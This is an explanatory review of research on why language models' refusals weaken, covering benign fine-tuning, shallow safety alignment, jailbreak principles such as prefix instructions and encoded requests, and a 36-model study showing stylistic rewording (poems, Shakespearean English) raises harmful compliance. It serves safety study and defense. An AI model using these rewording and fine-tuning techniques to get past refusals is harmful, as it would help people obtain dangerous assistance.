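# Overlap between instruction-tuning data and harmful prompts, and how it weakens refusals in language models

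## How chat models learn to refuse, and how later training weakens refusals

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama are language models, programs that predict text, that developers have trained further to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. This training uses instruction data, which pair ordinary requests with good answers, and safety data, which pair harmful requests with refusals or safe replies. There are usually far fewer safety examples. A harmful request often differs from an ordinary one only in its subject, asking for a list, a letter or a set of steps in words that thousands of harmless requests also use. Researchers have measured this resemblance in several ways, under names such as similarity and overlap, and have studied how far it explains why models comply with requests that developers meant them to refuse.

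### One request through the stages of training

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of refusing. Given a request for instructions on how to rob a bank, it might produce more questions, crime fiction or an actual plan. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models. Llama-2-7B produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%.

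In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the base model on pairs of instructions and good answers until it answers requests instead of continuing them. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this for a 65-billion-parameter model with only 1,000 pairs. Two hundred of the pairs came from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, with the title as the request and the article as the answer. A model can learn from such pairs to answer "how to" requests with steps, but they don't teach it to treat a request about robbing a bank differently from one about cooking an omelette.

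Safety data provide the separation. The LIMA training set included only 13 unpleasant requests with full or partial refusals, but these seem to have had some effect, since the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and did worse when the malice was implicit. Commercial developers use much more safety data and often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave the bank request to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with that kind of training, and it refused in one sentence.

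The last stage, fine-tuning, often happens outside the developer's control. A company or hobbyist trains the finished chat model further on a smaller dataset. The fine-tuning is called benign if that dataset contains no harmful requests or answers. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The tuned model answered the bank request with a numbered plan. A version trained the same amount on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, still refused.

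In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) represent the later training stages as a sequence of weights: $\theta_0$ for the base model, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ after training on safety data, and $\theta^*$ after training on the user's data. The last step minimizes the error on the user's data without limiting the error on the safety data. They therefore treat lost refusals as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old task while learning a new one. In their experiments, even training on GSM8K raised compliance with harmful requests. But they started from base versions of Llama-2 and Mistral and did the safety training themselves, and the resulting refusals may be easier to lose than those from Meta's own safety training.

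### Counting failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define it as

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\right]$$

where $H$ is a set of harmful requests and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ stands for the answer that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to request $x$. The bracket counts 1 if the judge labels the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. The name is a little misleading, since many tests involve no attacker. Qi and colleagues call the same fraction the "harmfulness rate" when nobody is attacking the model, and Cao and colleagues call it "harmful compliance".

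The measured rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the judge, which is now usually another language model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the paper that first drew wide attention to benign fine-tuning, used GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 5 against the developer's usage policy, and counted only the 5s as harmful. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after one pass through Alpaca, this gave a rate of 31.8%. On the same answers, a simple search for stock refusal phrases gave 44.6%, and three commercial or open moderation tools each flagged under 2%, because they look mainly for toxic or explicit language. When four of the researchers scored 400 answers by hand, their agreement with GPT-4 was moderate on the five-point scale (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.54) and strong when they reduced the scale to harmful or not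 (0.79). However, they split the two-way scale at 3, while the published rates count only 5s.

Later judges use somewhat different criteria. The judge in *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) decides only whether the model answered or declined. Cao and colleagues separate compliance from deflection, such as a lecture or a safe alternative. Their two judges, from different model families, agreed on compliance for 98.7% of the answers from the LoRA-tuned models. An ASR of 20% therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in every paper, and it is safer to compare rates before and after the later training within one experiment.

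### Ordinary data, weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues took two chat models that had extensive safety training and fine-tuned each for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, which are both general instruction sets. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
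| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message. Harmful data do far more damage. Ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%. With Alpaca, the rate fell to 27.3% after three passes over the data and 23.0% after five, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. In every case the researchers tested, refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, which led them to suspect that the original safety data covered some categories better than others.

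Later studies found the same effect in newer models. Cao and colleagues report that benign fine-tuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of 138 fine-tuned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The increase nearly always followed training on general or coding instructions and seldom followed training on math or medical questions. Guo and colleagues saw ASR rise from near 0% to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples.

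### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered an explanation of failed refusals that much later work builds on. It has two parts.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. An attacker might add a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin or which phrases it should avoid. Once the model has followed that instruction, a refusal no longer fits what it has written. To check that the content of the instruction mattered, Wei and colleagues reversed a list of rules against apologizing, and GPT-4 then complied with none of the harmful prompts.

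Wei and colleagues call the second part mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its refusals do not cover. For example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read and follow requests written in a computer encoding, and they often answered encoded harmful requests that they refused in plain English. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the prompts evaluated. However, Wei and colleagues could not inspect either model's training data, so the claim that the safety data lacked encoded requests is a reasonable inference from the models' behavior.

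The second principle implies that whenever developers add a new kind of instruction data without matching safety data, they widen the range of harmful requests that a model will help with. Suppose a model has learned to help with some range of requests but to refuse harmful ones only within a narrower range. It will refuse a harmful request that falls within both ranges and give a muddled reply to one that falls within neither. If a harmful request falls only within the first range, the model will help with it.

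Jan and colleagues found this kind of gap between tasks. They observe that public safety datasets consist mostly of requests to write text. They gave three models harmful requests for four tasks: writing text, writing code, translating and classifying. None of the models complied with any of the text-writing requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 91.8% of translation requests and 51.8% of classification requests, Llama-3.1-8B with 29.4% and 80.4%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 14.3% and 23.2%. Safety examples that spanned all four tasks lowered the rates, as predicted. But the prompts differed in subject as well as task, so task alone may not explain the gap. The researchers wrote many of the text and code requests themselves and took other material from collections of hateful and stereotyped sentences. Some people would also consider translating such a sentence less harmful than writing it, and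 the models may have complied with more translation requests for that reason.

The same reasoning applies to gaps much narrower than a whole task. If instruction data contain thousands of requests that open with "create a list of" and safety data contain few, refusals may fail to carry over to harmful requests with that opening. The opening is an example of a style pattern, the part of a request that sets the form of the answer. Competing objectives would also weaken refusals here, because training has repeatedly paired the phrase with a compliant answer. A correlation between overlap and ASR therefore cannot by itself show whether refusals failed because the instruction data reinforced compliance with the pattern or because the safety data included too few examples of it.

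### Style and the first few tokens

Form could matter this much if tuning teaches little besides form, as Zhou and colleagues proposed in their superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". As evidence, they tuned the LIMA model on just 1,000 examples, and people rated its answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of comparisons.

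The hypothesis has drawn criticism, partly for vagueness. Raghavendra and colleagues, whose results *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) summarizes, found that style stops improving after about 100 examples while reasoning goes on improving with more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the dispute turns on undefined words such as "knowledge". They define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to that model's weights:

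$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the weights $\theta$. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. In the experiments, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for some tasks. The experiments covered math, translation and instruction following, but not refusal.

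More direct evidence on refusal comes from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which reports that superficial changes to a base model are enough for safety but leave a gap on math and factual questions. So refusing may be one of the more format-like behaviors that tuning teaches. However, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that evidence from selected models does not establish that post-training changes only style, or that safety as a whole is an added filter.

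Qi and colleagues made a sharper claim in 2024, that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of the answer. They call this shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests. When the researchers supplied the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" to the base model, which had received no safety training, its harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also compared the base and chat models token by token along harmful answers, and found that the two models' predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later on. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to request $x$ shows why so small a change is enough:

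$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training drives the first factor, the probability of the opening token $h_1$, to zero, the whole product is zero even though the second factor is unchanged. The model then looks safe until something gets it past the opening. When five tokens of a harmful answer were already supplied, the chat model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

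Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a reason why learning is concentrated in the opening tokens. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, even a base model gives a high probability to continuing it as one, so training on the later tokens teaches the model little. In their idealized case, the base model gives each token after some position $t_c$ a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They prove that at the start of training, the gradient of the model's prediction at those positions (its sensitivity to changes in the weights) stays below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, almost all the learning falls on the opening tokens. Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely, since their measured probabilities are around 0.5, not near 1.

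Shallowness may also explain why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with pleasantries such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues observed that this mismatch produces unusually large updates at the first tokens, and they suspect that these updates disturb refusals as well. Consistent with this, when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a dialogue-summarization dataset, ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps and reached only 25.5% after more than 600. In another set of runs, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps cut the final ASR from 23.4% to 3.8% without reducing summary quality. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT lost almost no refusals when fine-tuned on the same data, so the damage evidently does not depend on a dataset's content alone.

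Papers from 2026, including *ShallowDefend* (2026), still start from this diagnosis, but shallowness seems to result from particular training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that ordering training examples in stages produced roughly three times as much total suppression of unsafe tokens as standard preference training, much of it deep in the answer.

### Engineered prompts and ordinary wording

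A refusal can fail because someone deliberately tries to defeat it. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt $P$ by submitting a modified prompt $P'$. The attacker changes the prompt but not the model, and the modified prompt often looks unlike anything an ordinary user would write.

Unlike a jailbreak, benign fine-tuning changed the model's weights while the bank request stayed the same word for word, and nobody was trying to defeat the refusal. A model may also have a weakness of this kind from its original training, which shows only when a harmful request happens to take a common form. The wording then varies between tests, as it does in a jailbreak, but stays within the range of what people normally type. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since an attacker who knows of such a weakness can exploit it deliberately.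 The remedies still differ, because a filter that looks for strange prompts may catch many engineered ones but will not catch a plainly worded request for a list.

### What counts as overlap

How much two prompts overlap depends on the measure. A request for a list of ways to rob a bank and a request for a list of ways to cook rice share most of their words, their grammar and the form of the answer, but not their subject. A question about how thieves hold up banks has the same subject as the robbery request but shares little of its wording.

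| Kind of overlap | What two texts share | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Words or whole phrases | Count the words or phrases in common |
| Format | The form of the answer, such as a list or a poem | Sort requests by the form they ask for |
| Sentence structure | A sentence pattern, meaning a recurring sequence of parts of speech | Label each word's part of speech and match the sequences |
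| Activations | Similar internal states in the model | Cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations |
| Gradients | A similar push on the model's weights | Cosine or dot product of the two gradients |

The first three measure surface overlap and can be computed from the text alone. The other two, representation similarity and gradient similarity, require access to a model, and their values vary between models.

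Gradient similarity has the most direct link to training. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the error on examples $a$ and $b$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on $a$ changes the error on $b$ by about $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$. If $b$ is a harmful request with a compliant answer and the dot product is positive, training on the harmless example $a$ makes that compliant answer more likely. He et al. (2024), whose method *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) outlines, selected harmless examples close to harmful data in activations or gradients, and fine-tuning on them weakened refusals. Guo et al. found that randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those ranked highest or lowest by gradient, which casts doubt on how much the selection matters. Fine-tuning on examples close to harmful data may be enough to weaken refusals, but refusals can also weaken without it.

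Studies also differ in which texts they compare. Some compare instruction data with harmful prompts, to test whether a model complies more readily with harmful requests that resemble the requests it learned to obey. Others compare two sets of training examples. He et al. compare harmless examples with harmful ones, and other studies compare later fine-tuning data with the original safety data, where similarity could mean that new answers overwrite old refusals. A dataset can be similar to the safety data but not to the harmful prompts used in testing, or the reverse, so a claim that similarity weakens refusals is unclear unless it specifies both texts and the measure.

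## Common instruction phrases in harmful requests: a test of 36 models

Many of the harmful requests that researchers use to test refusals contain phrases such as "create a list of", which are also common in instruction data. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested whether such phrases make models more likely to comply. They gave 36 chat models the same requests with and without the phrases, and 32 had a higher attack success rate (ASR) with them. For OLMo, a model family with public instruction data, the phrases in requests where ASR rose were also more frequent in that data.

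### Separating style from intent

The requests came from seven public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. AdvBench supplied the most (514) and MaliciousInstruct the fewest (99). The others were HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, StrongREJECT, XSTest and MedSafetyBench. The XSTest requests are blunt questions about obvious harms, while MedSafetyBench describes medical situations where the wrongdoing can be hard to spot.

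Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o reduce each request to its core intent, a short phrase that keeps the subject and uses only words from the request. The words it dropped counted as the style pattern. "Create a list of ways to rob a bank" would give the core intent "rob a bank" and the style pattern "create a list of ways to". An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, then checked the results. The researchers discarded any request that GPT-4o had left unchanged and looked over 100 random examples by hand. This left 2,134 requests, each in two versions.

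The style pattern is everything that GPT-4o removed from a request, which is mostly but not entirely style, so the split is less clean than the bank example suggests. One of the worked examples that the researchers gave GPT-4o asks how to plagiarize academic work without getting caught and use it for professional gain. Its core intent is just "Plagiarize academic work," which drops the wish to avoid detection and the motive, neither of which concerns the form of the answer. A HarmBench request about making a toxic compound loses the condition that the maker has no specialized tools. An AdvBench request for a script that attacks software becomes a phrase about attacking software, although the user wanted the script. The entailment check may miss such losses, because a detailed request usually implies a vaguer version of itself.

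### Measuring ASR inflation

ASR inflation is a model's ASR on the full requests minus its ASR on the core intents alone. With $H$ and $\theta$ as in the formula for ASR, let $c(x)$ be the core intent of request $x$, and let $y_\theta(x)$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Inflation}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\left[\,y_\theta(x) - y_\theta(c(x))\,\right]$$

Each request contributes 1 if the model gives a harmful answer only to the full version, −1 if only to the core intent, and 0 if the outcome is the same for both. Suppose that out of 100 requests, a model gives a harmful answer to 12 only in the full version and to 5 only as core intents. Its inflation is 7 percentage points, although the wording changed the outcome for 17 requests. Zero inflation could therefore mean that the wording made no difference or that its effects canceled out.

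The 36 models belong to five families with downloadable weights: Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google, Qwen from Alibaba, Mistral, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. A paired t-test comparing each model's two rates gave p = 0.0002, which means a difference this large would turn up about twice in 10,000 such experiments if style patterns had no average effect. This probably overstates the evidence somewhat, because the test treats the models as independent, but models from one family share much of their training.

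Inflation was highest in the Mistral models, followed by OLMo and Qwen. It was lowest in the Gemma and Llama models, some of which had negative inflation, meaning they complied less often with the full requests. All seven benchmarks produced inflation. It was most widespread on SORRY-Bench and MedSafetyBench, each of which raised ASR for 30 of the 32 models in an earlier version of the study.

Inflation did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date. Larger and later models in these families were evidently not generally less susceptible to style patterns, though the sample doesn't include the strongest proprietary models of 2026.

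GPT-4o both extracted the core intents and judged the answers, so its errors could have affected the result at both steps. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the judging with two models built to detect unsafe content. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with those of Llama-Guard-3-8B (Cohen's kappa 0.767) and better with those of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (0.858), and the pattern of inflation was much the same with all three judges. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the inflation, but this check doesn't test the extraction, because all three judges scored answers to the same core intents.

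### Adding styles to 50 core intents

To test the extraction separately, the researchers prepared 50 core intents by hand from the seven benchmarks and added six styles of their own to each. This gave every intent the same style patterns and ensured that no content was lost along with them. All six styles raised the average ASR across the 36 models.

| Added style | Average change in ASR (percentage points) |
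|---|---|
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |
| News story | +13.4 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Code function | +3.5 |
| List | +1.5 |

The effects varied considerably between models. Shakespearean English raised ASR in 31 of the 36, but the legal style did so in only 16. The list style raised ASR by an average of 1.5 points, which with 50 intents is less than one extra harmful answer per model.

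This control shows that style alone can change whether a model complies. It also complicates the idea that common phrases are the dangerous ones. People ask chat models for lists far more often than for Shakespearean English, yet the Shakespearean style had about 19 times the effect. One possible reason is that the list prompt used the slightly odd phrase "Create a list to", which may be less familiar to models than "create a list of". Another is mismatched generalization, since safety data probably contain few refusals of requests for Shakespearean English. If so, a style could be dangerous even if it is rare in instruction data.

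### Attention, length and complexity

To see why some models showed more inflation than others, Xiao and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other tokens in a text as it processes each one. Attention weights record how much it draws on each token. For every token in a request, the researchers combined the weights from all parts of the model before it began to answer. Writing $a_t$ for the combined weight of token $t$, $S$ for the tokens of the style pattern and $I$ for those of the core intent, the attention difference for a request is

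$$D = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} a_t - \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} a_t$$

A positive value means the average style token received more attention than the average intent token. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long style pattern from scoring high just because it is long.

The researchers averaged $D$ over all requests for each model, then compared the models' ranking by this average attention difference with their ranking by inflation. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.456. Models that attended relatively more to style patterns thus tended to show more inflation, but attention accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the inflation ranking. The correlation was 0.571 in the earlier version with 32 models, so it is fairly sensitive to the choice of models.

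Much of the correlation may come from differences between model families. In the earlier version, Mistral models generally had the highest attention difference and the highest inflation, while Gemma models had the lowest attention difference and little inflation. Any other difference between how Mistral and Google train their models could produce the same pattern. A correlation within each family would be more convincing, but each family has few models. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain a model's behavior.

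The correlation disappeared on two of the benchmarks. On XSTest, models refused nearly everything, with an average ASR of only 3% even for the full requests. This left little room for inflation and little difference between models to explain. On MedSafetyBench, the attention difference was close to zero for nearly every model, so ranking models by it gave hardly any information. The researchers connect both exceptions to how certain the models were about the intents, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its predictions over more possibilities, and the average was lowest on XSTest (0.880) and highest on MedSafetyBench (1.105). The attention measure may therefore be informative only for requests whose intent is neither blatant nor very ambiguous.

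Averaged over the 36 models, inflation was slightly greater for requests with longer style patterns (r = 0.129) and for those whose style patterns changed the request's readability more (r = 0.078). Both correlations are statistically significant, but with more than 2,000 requests even a tiny correlation usually is. Length accounts for under 2% of the variation in inflation and the change in readability for under 1%, so a developer could not use either to predict which requests will get past a model's refusals.

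### Overlap with OLMo's instruction data

None of these measurements involves training data, which outsiders can't examine for most of the 36 models. The instruction data for OLMo are public, however, in two collections called Tulu 2 and Tulu 3. Xiao and colleagues searched these collections for bigrams, or pairs of consecutive words, from the style patterns in the harmful requests. For example, "create a list of" contains the bigrams "create a", "a list" and "list of".

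Bigram overlap is a measure of how often the bigrams in a style pattern occur in a set of instructions. A simple way to compute it is to find the share of instructions that contain each bigram and average the shares:

$$O(s) = \frac{1}{|B(s)|}\sum_{b \in B(s)} f(b)$$

where $B(s)$ is the set of bigrams in style pattern $s$ and $f(b)$ is the share of instructions that contain bigram $b$.

For illustration, here is an invented dataset of five instructions:

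1. Create a list of healthy snacks.
2. Create a list of books about Rome.
3. Make a list of garden tools.
4. Write a poem about the sea.
5. Explain how tides work.

Suppose that three harmful requests use the style patterns below.

| Style pattern | Share of instructions containing each bigram | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| create a list of | create a: 2/5; a list: 3/5; list of: 3/5 | 0.53 |
| write a memo on | write a: 1/5; a memo: 0; memo on: 0 | 0.07 |
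| draw up an inventory of | all four bigrams: 0 | 0 |

If a model shows inflation on the requests for a list and a memo but not on the request for an inventory, the average overlap is 0.30 for the requests with inflation and 0 for the request without it. The example also shows that bigram overlap can miss similarities in meaning. An inventory is a kind of list, so a model that has learned to comply with requests for lists may also comply with the request for an inventory, even though its overlap is 0.

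In the real data, average overlap was significantly higher for requests that showed inflation than for those that remained unsuccessful. On average, the word pairs in style patterns that went with extra compliance in OLMo models had appeared more often in those models' instruction-tuning data. This is what one would expect if instruction tuning teaches a model to treat certain phrases as signs of an ordinary request.

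### How far the result supports a training explanation

The overlap result is a correlation within one family of models. It would be more informative if overlap with OLMo's data predicted inflation better in OLMo than in other models. Phrases that are common in Tulu are probably also common in Gemma's instruction data and in the web pages used to pretrain every model, so overlap with Tulu might predict inflation in Gemma just as well. In that case, the result would be weak evidence about OLMo's instruction tuning in particular. Using phrases that are frequent in Tulu but rare elsewhere would better isolate the effect of that tuning.

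The subjects of the requests could also produce the correlation. The benchmarks differ both in how they phrase requests and in how harmful or blatant the subjects are. XSTest requests are mostly short questions, and models refuse nearly all of them, so hardly any can show inflation. Other benchmarks contain more instructions to write or create something, often on subjects where models are less consistent. Pooling the benchmarks could therefore make instruction-like phrases look dangerous even if the subjects are responsible. Comparing overlap within each benchmark, and among requests of similar length, would help to separate the effects of phrasing and subject. The control with 50 intents avoids this problem by writing every intent in the same six styles, but it did not measure overlap.

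Tulu also contains some harmful requests. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which describes a combined version of the two collections, lists among its components WildJailbreak, a safety dataset that includes harmful requests and jailbreaks. A bigram count over everything would include phrases from requests that OLMo learned to refuse. Other components contain harmless requests that resemble ones a model should refuse, and *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that adding such prompts helped keep models from refusing safe requests. The refused requests don't explain the result, since training on them should make compliance less likely. But separate counts for answered and refused requests would show more directly whether phrases paired with compliance weaken refusals.

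Some of the measured ASR inflation may also come from models understanding the full request better, with no change in their readiness to refuse. "Rob a bank" is not really a request, and a model that receives only those words may ask what the user means or discuss bank robbery in general terms. The judge would then record no harmful answer, although the model hasn't refused. "Create a list of ways to rob a bank" makes clear what an answer would look like.

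Experiments with other kinds of rewording show that refusals and harmful answers can fall together. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the two separately for five models, using 370 harmful requests in five wordings: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. With the indirect wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused fewer requests (61.6%, down from 71.4%) but also gave fewer harmful answers (7.3%, down from 14.9%), partly because this wording sometimes turned a request for help into an abstract question. The judge found that the harmful intent survived in 82.4% of the indirect versions, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings. A lower ASR on core intents could likewise reflect vaguer prompts as well as firmer refusals.

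The 50-intent control partly answers this doubt. It compared all six styles with the same bare intents, so vagueness in those intents can't explain why Shakespearean English had so much more effect than a list. The list style also turns a bare phrase into a complete instruction, but it raised ASR by only 1.5 points. The increase should have been larger if completeness accounted for most of the inflation. However, the researchers curated these intents by hand, and the intents may have been clearer than the phrases GPT-4o extracted from the other requests.

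Zhou and colleagues also found a much less regular effect of wording than Xiao and colleagues did. No rewording raised the rate of harmful answers in all five models. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded version and the original, only six were statistically significant, and five of those were decreases. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5% when it received the requests in Chinese. The two studies' results are compatible, because translation and indirect questions are not style patterns. The more consistent direction in Xiao and colleagues' results may be partly because they compared complete requests with fragments, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared complete requests with one another. An experiment is still needed that keeps the request complete and swaps a common phrase for a rarer one with the same meaning, such as "draw up an inventory of" for "create a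 list of".

Even so, wording mattered for many individual requests. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the harmful requests got a safe answer in the original wording but a harmful one in at least one other. The researchers also sent the original wording five times to each of two models, at the setting that minimizes randomness. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, so random variation doesn't explain the differences. Harmless prompts were affected too, with models answering 6% to 18% of them in the original wording but refusing them in at least one other. The apparent weakness in refusals may therefore partly be a general sensitivity to wording.

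Observing finished models can't establish whether instruction data cause inflation, so Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on chosen styles and tested SafeStyle, a defense that adds refusals in those styles.

### Reporting core intents and styled requests separately

Whatever its cause, ASR inflation affects how to read a benchmark score. A model's ASR on a standard benchmark reflects both how readily it helps with the harmful subjects and how it responds to the benchmark's phrasing. Xiao and colleagues propose that benchmarks report ASR separately for core intents and styled requests.

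Two models could both have an ASR of 20% on a benchmark but score 18% and 5% on its core intents. The first complies almost as often when the requests are stated plainly, so its developers would probably need more safety data about those subjects. The second refuses most of the plainly stated requests, so training it on more refusals in the benchmark's common styles might help more. The 20% score alone would hide this difference. A single score could also make one benchmark look harder than another only because its requests contain more instruction-like phrases.

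The core-intent score would not be a purer measure of safety, though. Few people type bare phrases like "rob a bank" into a chat model, and ASR on such phrases may be low because they are unclear. Reporting refusals alongside harmful answers, as Zhou and colleagues do, would help, as would including a plain but complete version of each request. The styled score also depends on which styles the benchmark includes. In the 50-intent control, a benchmark of only lists would have shown almost no inflation, while one of only Shakespearean requests would have shown a great deal.

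For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing each intent in several wordings. They used five wordings per intent. On average, a single wording revealed 53% of the intents for which a model answered at least one of the five harmfully, and three wordings revealed 85%. These figures are specific to their wordings, three of which came from the same Chinese translation system. A test using common instruction styles might need more or fewer wordings. Testing several wordings is also useful for harmless requests. According to *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), benchmarks for unnecessary refusals mostly test each prompt on its own, so they can measure how often a model refuses but not whether a small change of wording would reverse its decision. That study instead uses groups of paraphrases with the same harmless intent.

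## Training one model on lists and poems

To find out whether instruction data caused the extra compliance in OLMo models, researchers would have to change the data and retrain the models. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) define the causal effect of a property of the training data as the measurable change in behavior that follows a controlled change to that property. They edit some of the documents that a model saw during pretraining, retrain it from a saved checkpoint, and compare the result with the original. By this definition, a property can be one of several causes, so removing it may not completely remove the behavior.

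Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless requests written in a fixed style, such as a list or a poem, and then gave it harmful requests in several styles. The attack success rate (ASR) rose most when the harmful requests were in the same style as the fine-tuning requests.

### The same instructions in different styles

The training data began as 1,000 instructions drawn at random from Alpaca, after the researchers had removed any that involved lists or poems. GPT-4o reduced each instruction to its core intent, as it had done with the harmful requests, and the researchers attached a fixed phrase to the beginning or end. An instruction about tomatoes would give these six versions:

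| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Diverse (original wording) | Write a guide that explains how to grow tomatoes. |
| Style removed | Explain how to grow tomatoes. |
| List, phrase first | Create a list to explain how to grow tomatoes. |
| List, phrase last | Explain how to grow tomatoes by creating a list. |
| Poem, phrase first | Write a poem to explain how to grow tomatoes. |
| Poem, phrase last | Explain how to grow tomatoes by writing a poem. |

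GPT-4o then wrote a separate answer for each version, and the researchers dropped any answer with safety-related content. The training sets therefore cover the same subjects, which removes the main doubt about the correlation in OLMo. But a request for a poem is now paired with a poem, so the experiment changes both the wording the model reads and the form it learns to write.

Training updated all the model's weights over two passes through the data, or only about 16 updates of 128 examples each. The researchers trained on five of the six versions, leaving out the one with style removed. They replaced none, half or all of the styled instructions with style-free ones, and repeated each run three times. They tested the resulting models on the same 2,134 harmful requests as before, each written in all six versions.

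### Matched and unmatched styles

ASR rose on every style of harmful request, whichever style the model had trained on, and it rose sharply when the training and test styles matched. Whether the phrase came first or last made little difference. The researchers repeated the experiment with news stories and legal documents, and ASR again rose most on the matching style.

Because ASR rose everywhere, a high rate after list training could simply mean that list training does more damage in general, or that harmful requests for lists are easier to get past a weakened model. Comparing two training styles on two test styles removes both possibilities. Let $\Delta_{LP}$ be the change in ASR on poem requests after list training, and define the other three combinations in the same way. The effect of matching is

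$$M = (\Delta_{LL} - \Delta_{LP}) + (\Delta_{PP} - \Delta_{PL})$$

Any general damage from list training adds equally to $\Delta_{LL}$ and $\Delta_{LP}$, so it cancels in $M$. If poem requests are easier in general, that adds equally to $\Delta_{PP}$ and $\Delta_{LP}$ and also cancels. A positive $M$ therefore means the match between training style and request style matters, and the sharp rise for both matched styles implies $M$ was positive here.

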